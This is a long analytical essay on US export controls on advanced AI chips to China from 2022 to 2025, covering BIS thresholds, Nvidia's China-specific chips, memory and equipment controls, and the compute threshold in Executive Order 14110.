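The actual gaps have been about this large. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare Nvidia's B300, its best chip of 2025, with the H20, the most powerful one it could sell to China under the limits BIS set in October 2023. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar. Matching 1,000 B300s would therefore take 23,600 H20s and about five times the money. A large company or an army could easily afford to match $10 million worth of B300s this way, but matching $10 billion worth would cost more than $50 billion, and the buyer would also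 have to find the electricity to run the H20s. A fixed limit therefore hinders the largest projects much more than small ones.

A company would usually need more old chips than the table shows, because chips spend more time exchanging data as more of them are connected. But the gap would be smaller for work that depends mainly on memory speed. The speed at which the best chips read their memory grew by only 29.6 per cent a year, so the gap after five years would be a factor of 3.7 rather than 13.7.

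Some of the policy's designers and critics agree that a larger number of chips can make up for lower quality. CSIS believes the 2022 rule underestimated how far Chinese developers could get with large quantities of weaker chips. Saif Khan, who helped design the controls, told The Wire China that companies could offset the limits of weakened chips by buying enough of them. A limit on the speed of each chip therefore gives the United States a lead in total compute only if Chinese buyers also run short of money, electricity or chips.

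### A small yard and a high fence

In April 2023 two senior officials described a much more modest policy. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* (2023), Yellen said that the government's national security measures were not meant to win an economic advantage or "stifle China's economic and technological modernization", and promised that they would be narrow and aimed at clear objectives. A week later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), Sullivan said the United States was protecting its foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few products. He rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" and promised that controls would stay focused on technology that "could tilt the military balance".

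These assurances do not strictly contradict the 2022 speech. The yard is the set of technologies the government controls, and the lead is how far ahead it wants to be in each of them. A government could seek an enormous lead in a few products and leave everything else alone. According to The Wire China, Biden gave his staff both kinds of instruction, telling them to "use a scalpel" on the export controls and to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly.

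The two aims are hard to combine because chips have many uses. In 2022 Sullivan said that advances in computing were producing discoveries in virtually every scientific field, creating economic growth and modernising armed forces. Withholding the best chips from every buyer in China would hold back some of that growth, whatever officials intended. Yellen accepted that the measures might have economic effects, and her assurance concerned only their purpose.

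A fixed limit also expands the "small yard" of restricted chips without any new rule, because ordinary chips eventually exceed it. At the average growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for all Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the successors of a chip with a fifth of the permitted speed exceed the limit in a little over three years. BIS could keep the yard small by raising the limit, but that would return it to a sliding scale. It cannot both keep the limit fixed to build the largest lead and restrict only the most advanced chips of the day.

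BIS also expanded the controls deliberately. Its head, Alan Estevez, said "We're not done" at the Washington think tank CNAS on 27 October 2022, less than three weeks after the first rule, and promised to keep up as technology advanced. By the end of 2024 the controls covered more chips, more countries, more chipmaking tools and advanced memory. CSIS interprets the memory controls as an attempt to keep China "at least two generations behind", which sounds much like the policy Sullivan had said was out of date.

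Triolo argues that the yard grew because officials never settled what "advanced" meant. The October 2022 controls on logic chip factories started at the 16/14-nanometre generation, although leading companies had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres. He also counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added to the Entity List since 2022. His complaint about chips is well supported, but he is less convincing when he says that the yard took in the supply chains for wind turbines, electric vehicles and batteries. He identifies no export control on those goods, and when Sullivan called leadership in clean energy a national security imperative, he was mainly arguing for investment at home.

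Defenders of the controls see much of the growth as repair. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export administration at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that officials had drawn the line with the information they had and had to keep updating it as that information changed. In October 2024, Sullivan (2024), in *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda*, listed four questions that officials asked before imposing a control:

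- Is the technology, or will it become, foundational to national security?
- Does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors are trying hard to close, or is it behind and open to coercion?
- Do competitors have immediate substitutes?
- How broad a coalition could support the control?

He concluded that "the yard is small and we're not looking to expand it needlessly". The questions would rule out many pointless controls, such as a ban on something China can easily buy elsewhere. But they don't limit how far ahead the United States should be in a technology that passes, and they don't cover the cost of a control to American companies.

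Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, wrote that the Biden administration had got the scope, scale and timing of the controls right, despite some flaws. Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass thought the policy was too timid. In a response for Brookings, he wrote that reducing risk in trade with China was not enough and that the two economies had to be separated.

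Some officials doubted the controls' stated purpose or their chance of success. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, told The Wire China that the controls were really about economic competition and called the military explanation "a nice lie". He did not help make the 2022 decision, so his remark is an opinion about other people's motives. Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department when BIS wrote the rules, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

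### What evidence could show success

Sullivan gave no number, date or measure for a lead "as large as possible," so no one can check whether the US has achieved it. Supporters can treat slow Chinese progress as proof that the controls work and fast progress as a reason to tighten them.

A fair test would specify the kind of lead and compare it with the lead the United States would have had without controls. The g^t gap can't show this because it compares the best chip with the best one that can legally be sold to China, and it would be just as wide if Chinese companies smuggled in everything they needed. Del Sozzo and colleagues say that their estimates assume the controls are effective and that nobody outside US control makes a comparable chip.

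Researchers could assess the effect on chip design by comparing the speed and output of Chinese chips after 2022 with their earlier trend, but they would have to separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese subsidies. To measure total compute, they would need to count the chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled, rented and made at home, and much of that information is secret. The best evidence on military use would be a weapons or intelligence programme that the PLA delayed or abandoned for lack of chips. Purchasing records like those CSET studied might provide weaker evidence, such as units accepting older chips or paying far more than commercial buyers.

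The test would also have to include the cost to American companies. Triolo says the government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls. He cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found export controls impose significant costs on the domestic firms producing the technologies the controls are supposed to protect.

Finally, officials would have to say how long the lead should last. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap will persist. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from rivals in the United States and continental Europe. But a policy that fails over several decades may still delay a competitor for five years. Whether five years is enough depends on what the United States expects to do with the time, which Sullivan did not specify.

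## October 2022: restricting a whole country because its military cannot be separated out

BIS first stopped sales of the best AI chips to all of China by using a rule about military customers. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traces the letter to section 744.21 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a military user. Nvidia gave investors the same reason in a filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. But the requirement covered every Chinese buyer, including civilian ones such as video websites as well as military ones such as air force laboratories.

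On 7 October BIS published a rule that applied the restriction to all chip companies. The rule also covered supercomputers, chip factories and the work of American engineers. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), called the rule "an effective embargo" on the technology behind certain advanced chips and supercomputers.

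### The purposes BIS gave

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the rule mainly by citing China's military modernisation, including its weapons of mass destruction, and its human rights abuses. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It said China was also using it to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Its human rights concern was that AI tools that process huge amounts of data helped the state monitor and track its citizens.

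The preamble mentions AI several times, mostly as something that advanced chips make possible. BIS noted that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and said it intended to limit China's ability to "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for uses contrary to American interests. That phrase comes closest to targeting AI itself, but BIS still tied it to particular uses. BIS did not mention AI models or how companies train them. It came nearest in the technical notes to the chip entry, where it explained how to count the operations of artificial neurons with "modifiable weights".

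Officials used similar language in public. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Alan Estevez said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". He was describing a restriction on certain customers, although the rule applied to all customers in China.

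Estevez said more directly in a 2026 interview with The Wire China that the controls were meant to slow the development of AI for military applications in China and to "sustain as big a gap as we could", much as Sullivan had proposed in September 2022. He compared better chips to better radar, and said the United States never wanted to put its forces into a fair fight. The interview supports the view that the policy had a military purpose, but Estevez gave it three and a half years after the controls were introduced, when AI had become far more prominent. The press release is better evidence of what officials were willing to say at the time.

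### The two chip limits and the A100

BIS created the chip entry 3A090 with this rule. A chip fell under the 2022 version only if it met two conditions:

- Its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia rated the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 per cent over the limit. Its connections to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the A100 narrowly met both conditions.

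Nvidia had told investors that the thresholds in the August letter were "roughly equivalent to the A100". BIS seems to have deliberately based its thresholds on a product already on sale. It did not explain in the preamble why it chose 4,800 or 600, or connect either number to anything a weapons designer or an army needs to compute.

According to CSIS, BIS included the second condition because of how companies train large AI models. They split the work across thousands of chips that repeatedly exchange results, so fast connections matter a great deal. A games console also needs a powerful processor, but that processor doesn't need to share work with thousands of others. By requiring both properties, BIS could restrict chips for data centres and leave most consumer electronics alone.

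An application to sell a restricted chip to China faced a presumption of denial, whoever the buyer was. CSIS points out that this applied even to an American company running a data centre in China. A Chinese company's data centre in India could still buy the chips, because the rule depended on the chips' destination, not the buyer's ownership. CSIS warned that Chinese cloud companies could order 10 per cent more chips than they needed abroad and smuggle the extra ones home. BIS was using China's territory as a substitute for its military, so the rule only partly addressed any concern that Chinese companies share technology with the army.

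### Supercomputers, factories and American engineers

BIS also added an end-use control, which required sellers to get a licence for certain less powerful parts if they knew the parts would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling.

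Scientists use these long number formats to simulate physical events such as explosions and airflow. AI developers can usually use shorter ones. The definition therefore fits the older worry about nuclear weapons laboratories better than the worry about AI, although a large enough AI data centre could also meet it.

BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule for 28 organisations already on the Entity List. They included the university and supercomputing centres it had listed since 2015, and companies better known for surveillance, such as the camera maker Dahua and the face-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii. CSIS says these organisations could no longer have any type of chip made abroad.

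The controls on chipmaking were meant to stop China from replacing the chips it could no longer buy. BIS required a licence for certain advanced chipmaking machines bound for China. It also required one for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew that the item would help to develop or make chips at a Chinese factory that produced any of the following, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security:

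- Logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below that use non-planar transistors, which rise above the chip's surface
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or below
- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more

BIS reviewed licence applications for Chinese-owned factories under a presumption of denial, and those for foreign-owned factories case by case. SMIC had just begun mass production at 14 nanometres. Because the rule barred even older equipment from that production line, CSIS concluded that the United States was trying to put it out of business. BIS also restricted parts for Chinese companies that wanted to build their own chipmaking machines.

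Finally, BIS restricted what "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, could do for advanced Chinese chip factories. They now needed a licence to ship equipment to these factories, arrange shipments or service the machines, even if the equipment came from another country and contained nothing under US jurisdiction. The requirement also applied to engineers who maintained machines in China without exporting anything.

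### The argument for refusing every buyer

The case for a country-wide control is that advanced chips help China's armed forces use AI, and sellers cannot tell which chips, or which products made with them, will reach those forces. On this view, the United States should refuse every buyer in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the second claim most clearly when it explained the limits on work by US persons. Earlier restrictions generally applied only if those persons knew that they were contributing to a forbidden use. BIS wrote that military-civil fusion had weakened those restrictions because it "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". BIS would now require a licence even when an American supplier could not determine the precise use. It explained the controls on the chips themselves more briefly, citing military-civil fusion in general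 terms and basing the presumption of denial on the risk of misuse.

Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst who was not speaking for BIS, gave the fullest version of the argument. He described the administration's position as a reply to Beijing that if China insisted on military-civil fusion, the only realistic way to prevent military use was to end all sales.

CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* (2023) supports the first claim with the experience of the US armed forces. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to speed up its adoption of AI, and found that its existing computers were completely unsuited to the work. Maven's budget eventually rose to more than $250 million a year, and a significant share went on specialised computing equipment. Allen says that the Chinese military met the same problem at about the same time. Maven is good evidence that an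 army adopting AI on a large scale needs a lot of chips, but it is less useful for estimating how many the Chinese military had bought or would buy.

The second claim had the support of a decade of sales through dealers and false names. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these two claims alone. It also depends on how much harm the military buyers could do and how much the United States would lose by refusing everyone else. Let q be the share of chips that benefit the military, h the harm from each of those chips, and b the benefit to the United States of each remaining sale. If the only options are to serve everyone or no one, and a ban works perfectly, a ban is better when:

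q × h > (1 − q) × b

If one chip in a thousand benefits the military, a ban is worthwhile only if the harm from that chip is more than 999 times the benefit of an ordinary sale. Someone could therefore accept everything BIS wrote about military-civil fusion and still oppose the ban, because they thought very few chips would benefit the military or that each one would do only modest harm. Estevez told The Wire China that officials considered the impact on industry before each major control, but in the preamble BIS estimated only how many more licence applications it would receive.

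### How few chips a military buyer needs

BIS's estimate of license applications suggests that most of the affected trade was commercial. BIS expected 1,600 more applications a year because of the chip controls and five because of the supercomputer control. Under its earlier military rule, it had received two or three a year. BIS didn't identify the 1,600 applicants' customers, and some applications would cover chips sent to China for assembly, but there is no sign that it expected hundreds of orders for the Chinese military.

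Nvidia's figures also suggest that the Chinese military bought only a small share of the chips sold in China. In August 2022 the company warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2022). Even at $20,000 a chip, that would be 20,000 chips. The public military contracts that CSET found for all of 2020 covered 97. The true military total was probably higher, since Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* notes that the armed forces awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December of that year. But those contracts could have been for anything, and a great many of them would have to be for chips to bring the total near 20,000.

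Some commentators also argued that weapons don't need advanced chips. The South China Morning Post reported in October 2022 that the main processor of the American F-35 fighter was about as fast as an Intel consumer chip from around 2004, made with a 90-nanometre process. Armed forces take years to develop equipment and prefer stable chips that resist interference. An Nvidia spokesperson has since told The Wire China that China's millions of domestic chips are "more than enough for every military use", though Nvidia has an interest in saying so.

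The comparison with the F-35 is a good objection to the rule's factory controls. BIS justified them partly by saying that China was making advanced chips for weapons systems, but it named no weapon that contained a chip beyond its thresholds. The comparison has little relevance to the A100, a data-centre chip, because an air force can use powerful computers to design a missile or sort satellite images and still put a 20-year-old type of chip in its aircraft.

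Small orders are easy to smuggle, which is a harder problem for the ban. CSET describes a military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Estevez argues that smugglers can supply only "a little drip here, a little drip there". That is probably too little for China's needs as a whole, but it is enough for a laboratory that wants sixteen chips.

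Military demand continued after the ban. Tom's Hardware reports that the New York Times examined 3,800 procurement records and found about 500 attempts by the Chinese military to get Nvidia hardware. One cybersecurity unit wanted A100 servers to crack passwords. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, counted 177 procurement records that mention the A100. It found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so the controls made buying harder, but it concluded that they had not cut off access. A tender proves only that a unit wanted a chip, but the records make it hard to argue that the country-wide rule solved the problem of dealers.

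### The reply that AI is general-purpose

Supporters of the ban can answer that counting military orders misses most of the military benefit, because the armed forces also use AI trained by civilian companies. A model that answers customers' questions can also translate intercepted messages or write computer code for an attack. This would make q much larger in the formula above, since many apparently civilian chips would then count.

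CSET's researchers found evidence for this in procurement documents from 2023 to 2026. Military units asked suppliers for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and companies had trained many of these models on American-designed chips. In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. In another document, the military requested a system that would use DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles. The researchers conclude that slowing China's leading commercial AI companies would also slow the military's use of AI. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* likewise describes the chips used for large language models as helping China's military directly and indirectly.

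This is a better argument for a country-wide control than the one about hidden buyers. It gives officials a reason to refuse sales even to a company that would never resell a chip, and it means that the number of chips in military buildings is a poor measure of the danger.

However, the evidence is limited. The documents record what units asked for, and CSET accepts that they don't support comprehensive claims about how the military has adopted AI. They also don't show that a unit needed the newest model, since an older or weaker one might have been good enough for translation. And because they date from after the rule, they can't show what officials knew in October 2022.

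The reply also changes the policy's purpose. If the danger comes from good civilian models, the United States has a reason to hold back China's AI industry as a whole, including companies with no military connections. CSIS described the 2022 controls as an attempt to "strangle the Chinese AI industry". Despite official denials, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington Raises Stakes in War on Chinese Technology* inferred from the growing set of US measures a wider aim of slowing China's development as a high-technology economy. BIS did not claim either purpose in the preamble.

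The ban harms people whose work has nothing to do with weapons. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists medical use among China's reasons for wanting advanced chips. A hospital that wants a restricted chip to study scans can't get one, because BIS has no way to separate the hospital's chips from those that might train a militarily useful model. Whether that is fair depends on how much the ban slows the development of such models, and Nvidia soon found a way to keep selling chips that could train them.

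### The A800 and H800

A chip needed a licence under the entry only if it met both of BIS's conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by making chips that met only one. It introduced the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. Fortune (2023) describes them as cleverly modified and renamed versions of the A100 and H100, with the same processing power but slower connections.

| Chip | TPP (limit 4,800) | Connection speed (limit 600 GB/s) | Restricted under the 2022 chip entry |
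|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | Below 600 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | Above 600 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | Below 600 | No |

Nvidia broke no rule by doing this. The H800's TPP was more than three times BIS's threshold, but the rule did not cover chips whose connections were slow enough, and it would not have covered a chip ten times as powerful with connections that slow.

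The effect of the slower connections depends on the share of training time that chips spend exchanging data. If that share is s, and each exchange takes k times as long as before, the whole run takes (1 − s) + s × k times as long. Suppose chips spend a fifth of their time on exchanges and the new connections run at two-thirds of the old speed. Then k is 1.5 and the run takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 times as long, so a 29-day run would take about 32 days. Engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while they exchange data, and Chinese developers did train successful models on H800s.

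The connection limit would not slow work that fits on a single chip. It therefore most affected companies training large models across thousands of chips, and least affected a small military laboratory. That is a strange result for a rule about military customers. It suggests that whoever chose the limit was thinking about large AI systems, as CSIS believed, even though BIS left AI models out of its stated reasons.

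If a chip fell outside the limit, sellers again had to ask who the customer was and what the chip was for, which BIS had just said was becoming harder to tell. WireScreen also found the A800 in Chinese procurement records. CSET explains that BIS revised the rule in October 2023 partly to address gaps that had become apparent over the year.

### Japan and the Netherlands

The chipmaking controls had a different weakness, because American companies make many of the machines a modern chip factory needs, but Japanese and Dutch companies make others. The best known is the Dutch company ASML, and the first Trump administration had already worked to stop it selling its most advanced machines to China. If the United States acted alone, Chinese factories could buy more from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and American companies would lose sales without much effect on China. According to CSIS, the United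 States, Japan and the Netherlands together account for nearly 90 per cent of global sales of advanced chipmaking equipment.

BIS consulted allies before October 2022 but described its new controls as unilateral. It could have used the foreign direct product rule to restrict more foreign machines, but Estevez preferred to negotiate. He told The Wire China that some other governments would have been happier if Washington had imposed the rule, because they could then have blamed the Americans for the lost sales.

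The Netherlands and Japan announced controls in March 2023, but neither publicly adopted the American argument about China. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that the controls were necessary for national and international security, but her letter did not name China. Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said his country's controls were meant to prevent military use of the technology and were not aimed at any particular country. Estevez says the allies acted for the same reason as the United States, out of worry about the modernisation of the Chinese armed forces, which may be true, but he is an American official describing other governments' motives.

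The United States stopped its companies from servicing machines at advanced Chinese factories, while the Dutch and Japanese rules still allowed routine servicing. Estevez defended the difference by saying that the allies had restricted major repairs and that Chinese engineers could do the routine work themselves.

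## 2023 and 2024: frontier AI models become a named target

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China, and it gave a new reason for withholding such chips. In 2022 BIS had treated AI mostly as something that advanced chips make possible, but it now named "frontier AI models", the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and listed the weapons and military tasks they might improve. Because the best-known frontier models came from commercial companies, the new reason applied to companies that had never sold anything to an army.

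### How the wording changed

In the October 2023 preamble, BIS named "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks. BIS said the models it singled out could help China design and use weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and could make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate.

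BIS had said much the same about the second harm in 2022, when it was describing advanced computing in general. The argument now included an extra step, in which the chips were used to train a model that military planners could then use.

BIS also gave a longer list of dangers from "frontier AI models that have the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". The list included unmanned combat systems, software that recognises targets, guidance for hypersonic weapons, and cyber attacks.

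The next rule's preamble named some different harms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published that December, restricted a type of memory that "advanced" AI models need. The agency warned of military and intelligence uses, powerful cyber operations and mass surveillance, and said the technology could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD".

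That last harm is an odd reason for an export control on China. A Chinese weapons laboratory already employs experts, so a model that helps amateurs would be far more useful to a terrorist group than to the laboratory. BIS did not explain how restricting China's memory supply would keep such a model from terrorists. It could have argued that some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run them, but it did not do so in its account of the rule's national security reasons.

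In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its due diligence rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The rule repeated the main claim of October 2023 with small changes. BIS now referred to "large AI foundation models", without the words "dual-use" or "capabilities of concern", and added autonomous weapons to the things these models could improve. Officials may only have been shortening the sentence, but read literally, the new wording treated all large models as dangerous, whatever a particular model could do.

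### From connection speed to performance density

Nvidia had avoided the 2022 limits by slowing the connections between its chips. According to WTTL's *Raimondo*, the leaders of the House committee on China, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the Commerce Department to lower the limit on connection speed, then 600 gigabytes per second. They argued that the redesigned chips could still train AI models efficiently. Nvidia could have avoided a lower limit too, by slowing the connections again.

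BIS dropped connection speed from its limits. It said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and that the new limits were meant to ensure it controlled chips for AI training. BIS had not explained its numbers in 2022, but it now judged whether a chip was dangerous by its capability for training AI models.

The second measure in the new limits was performance density:

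performance density = TPP / applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area, measured in square millimetres, includes the area of processing dies made with non-planar transistors, the kind used in advanced manufacturing.

BIS added a density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips. Suppose Nvidia divided an H100, which has a TPP of 15,832, into four smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit of 4,800, but a customer could buy all four and have the same total computing power. Dividing a chip reduces its TPP and its area by the same proportion, so its density stays the same and the smaller chips are still controlled. The density test doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, but a buyer would need about ten chips just under that threshold to match one H100.

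The Bureau of Industry and Security set two levels of control for data-centre chips:

- **Licence required:** a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **Notification required for China:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The second level covered chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems. An exporter had to notify BIS, and the government then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. BIS left out chips not designed or marketed for data centres with a TPP below 4,800. More powerful gaming chips needed only a notification.

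The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, which was enough to put it over the main limit now that its slow connections no longer made a difference. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* gives the silicon area of the Hopper family, which includes the H800, as about 800 square millimetres. Dividing the H800's TPP of 15,832 by that area gives a density of about 19.8, more than three times the higher density limit.

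Nvidia responded with three new chips for China, the most powerful of which was the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both give the same TPP:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's score of 2,368 is 32 points below 2,400, where the first notification test begins. If the chip has the usual Hopper area of 800 square millimetres, its density is 2,368 / 800 = 2.96, which is below the 3.2 in the other notification test. The table compares the H20 with two imaginary chips.

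| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,832 | 800 | 19.8 | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 800 | 2.96 | None |
| Slightly faster H20 | 2,400 | 800 | 3.0 | Notification |
| H20's speed on a smaller die | 2,368 | 300 | 7.9 | Licence |

SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described the three products as "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and density. According to Wccftech, only 78 of the 144 processing blocks on the H20's large die were active. Inactive blocks add nothing to total processing performance (TPP) but still count towards die area, so they lower performance density. Nvidia also slowed the active blocks on the operations BIS counts. In a general computing test the H20 was only 28 per cent slower than the best H100, but its TPP was 85 per cent lower.

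Nvidia designed the H20 to keep almost all the capabilities that BIS's limits did not measure. Its connections run at 900 gigabytes per second, above the old limit, and its memory delivers 4.0 terabytes per second. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists 4.8 terabytes per second for the newer H200, so the H20 had about five-sixths of the H200's memory speed with 15 per cent of its TPP. Running finished models depends heavily on memory, so the H20 was much better at that than at training new ones. BIS had chosen limits that fitted its concern about training, and the H20 later became the centre of the argument over selling chips to China.

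The new limits were still much tighter than those of 2022. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were delivered, so a Chinese company's data centre in India could no longer buy them without a licence. This suited a concern about models better than one about hardware, because a company can train a model abroad and send the weights home over the internet without moving the chips. BIS had noticed Chinese companies using foreign data centres, but it only asked cloud companies and others for comments about renting access to chips.

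### Executive Order 14110 and the figure of 10²⁶

On 30 October 2023, less than two weeks after BIS released the chip rules, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a "dual-use foundation model", how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found, but it did not restrict chip exports. The order defined such models by dangerous abilities, including helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyber attacks and evading human control.

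A company can't test for those abilities before training a model, but can calculate how much computing the training will take. The order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Outside estimates for training GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, were around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

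BIS's chip limits use TPP, which measures the speed of one chip, while the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures the total computation used to train a model. The order also required companies to report large computing clusters, with a provisional threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. A company would need about 101,000 H100s to reach that. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Finishing the same run in the same time on H20s would take about 670,000 chips, even if their connections caused no extra delay. The export limits made a reportable model far more expensive to train on chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China, though not impossible.

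This order made training compute an official marker of danger, so a model would get special government attention because of the number of operations used to train it, before anyone had shown what it could do. The December 2024 preamble repeats two of the order's concerns, non-experts making weapons and powerful cyber operations, in very similar words. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which it designed to control the worldwide spread of large chip clusters and the weights of some advanced models.

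A count of operations is convenient because officials and companies can agree on it in advance, but it only indirectly measures what a model can do. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting requirement. BIS's chip rules stayed in force because they were based on a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act.

### Why BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor so that data can move between the two very quickly. A fast processor is of little use if it spends most of its time waiting for data. Suppose a model's weights take up 80 gigabytes, and a chip has to read all of them to produce each new piece of text. If its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, the chip can produce 50 pieces a second. With memory a tenth as fast, it can produce only five, however powerful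 its processor. The law firm Thompson Hine calls HBM critical to both training and running AI models at scale.

TPP does not measure memory, and until December 2024 BIS had no country-wide control on HBM as a separate product. Chinese chip designers could therefore import HBM to make up for part of what they lacked at home. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that Huawei got most of its HBM for AI chips from Samsung. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominated the market. CSIS cites an estimate that HBM accounted for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

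The new rule set a presumption of denial for licenses to sell advanced HBM to China or to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. CSIS puts the threshold for advanced HBM at a bandwidth of 3.3 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory package. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cover the Korean manufacturers, which depend on American chipmaking equipment. Manufacturers could still sell HBM2, introduced in 2016, but only directly to the final user, who, according to CSIS, could not use it for AI or build it into AI chips.

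Under that condition, a Chinese company with no military customers could buy the older memory for other purposes, but not for AI. BIS restricted AI use itself, though it justified the restriction by citing the military, intelligence and other dangers that might follow.

The H20 contained 96 gigabytes of HBM3, a newer type of memory than Samsung could sell to Huawei separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. The memory control therefore mainly restricted Chinese companies that wanted to make competing AI chips. CSIS describes the control's goal as degrading China's AI industry, which goes further than anything BIS wrote in the preamble. The agency said that China wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry to help it build a world-class military by 2049.

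BIS tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment for the same reason. According to CSIS, one aim was to hinder multipatterning, a technique that lets factories make finer circuits with older machines. SMIC had used it to produce AI chips for Huawei. BIS also claimed authority over some foreign equipment merely because it contained a chip made with American tools. It exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, but South Korea did not qualify.

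### Why foundries had to check who designed a chip

The January 2025 rule addressed the risk that Chinese designers would misdescribe controlled chips when ordering them from foundries, which often relied on customers to say how powerful the finished product would be.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. By January 2025 the bureau had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. The H100, for example, has about 80 billion transistors and more than three times the permitted total processing performance of 4,800. At the same performance per transistor, a chip would need only about 24 billion transistors to reach that limit.

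Packaging creates another problem, because a customer can order a die just below the warning level and have a different company combine it with other parts into a much more powerful product. The foundry may never see the result. Even when the foundry does the packaging, its contract may forbid it to examine the customer's confidential design, and BIS said a chip's performance can be hard to judge from a design file anyway.

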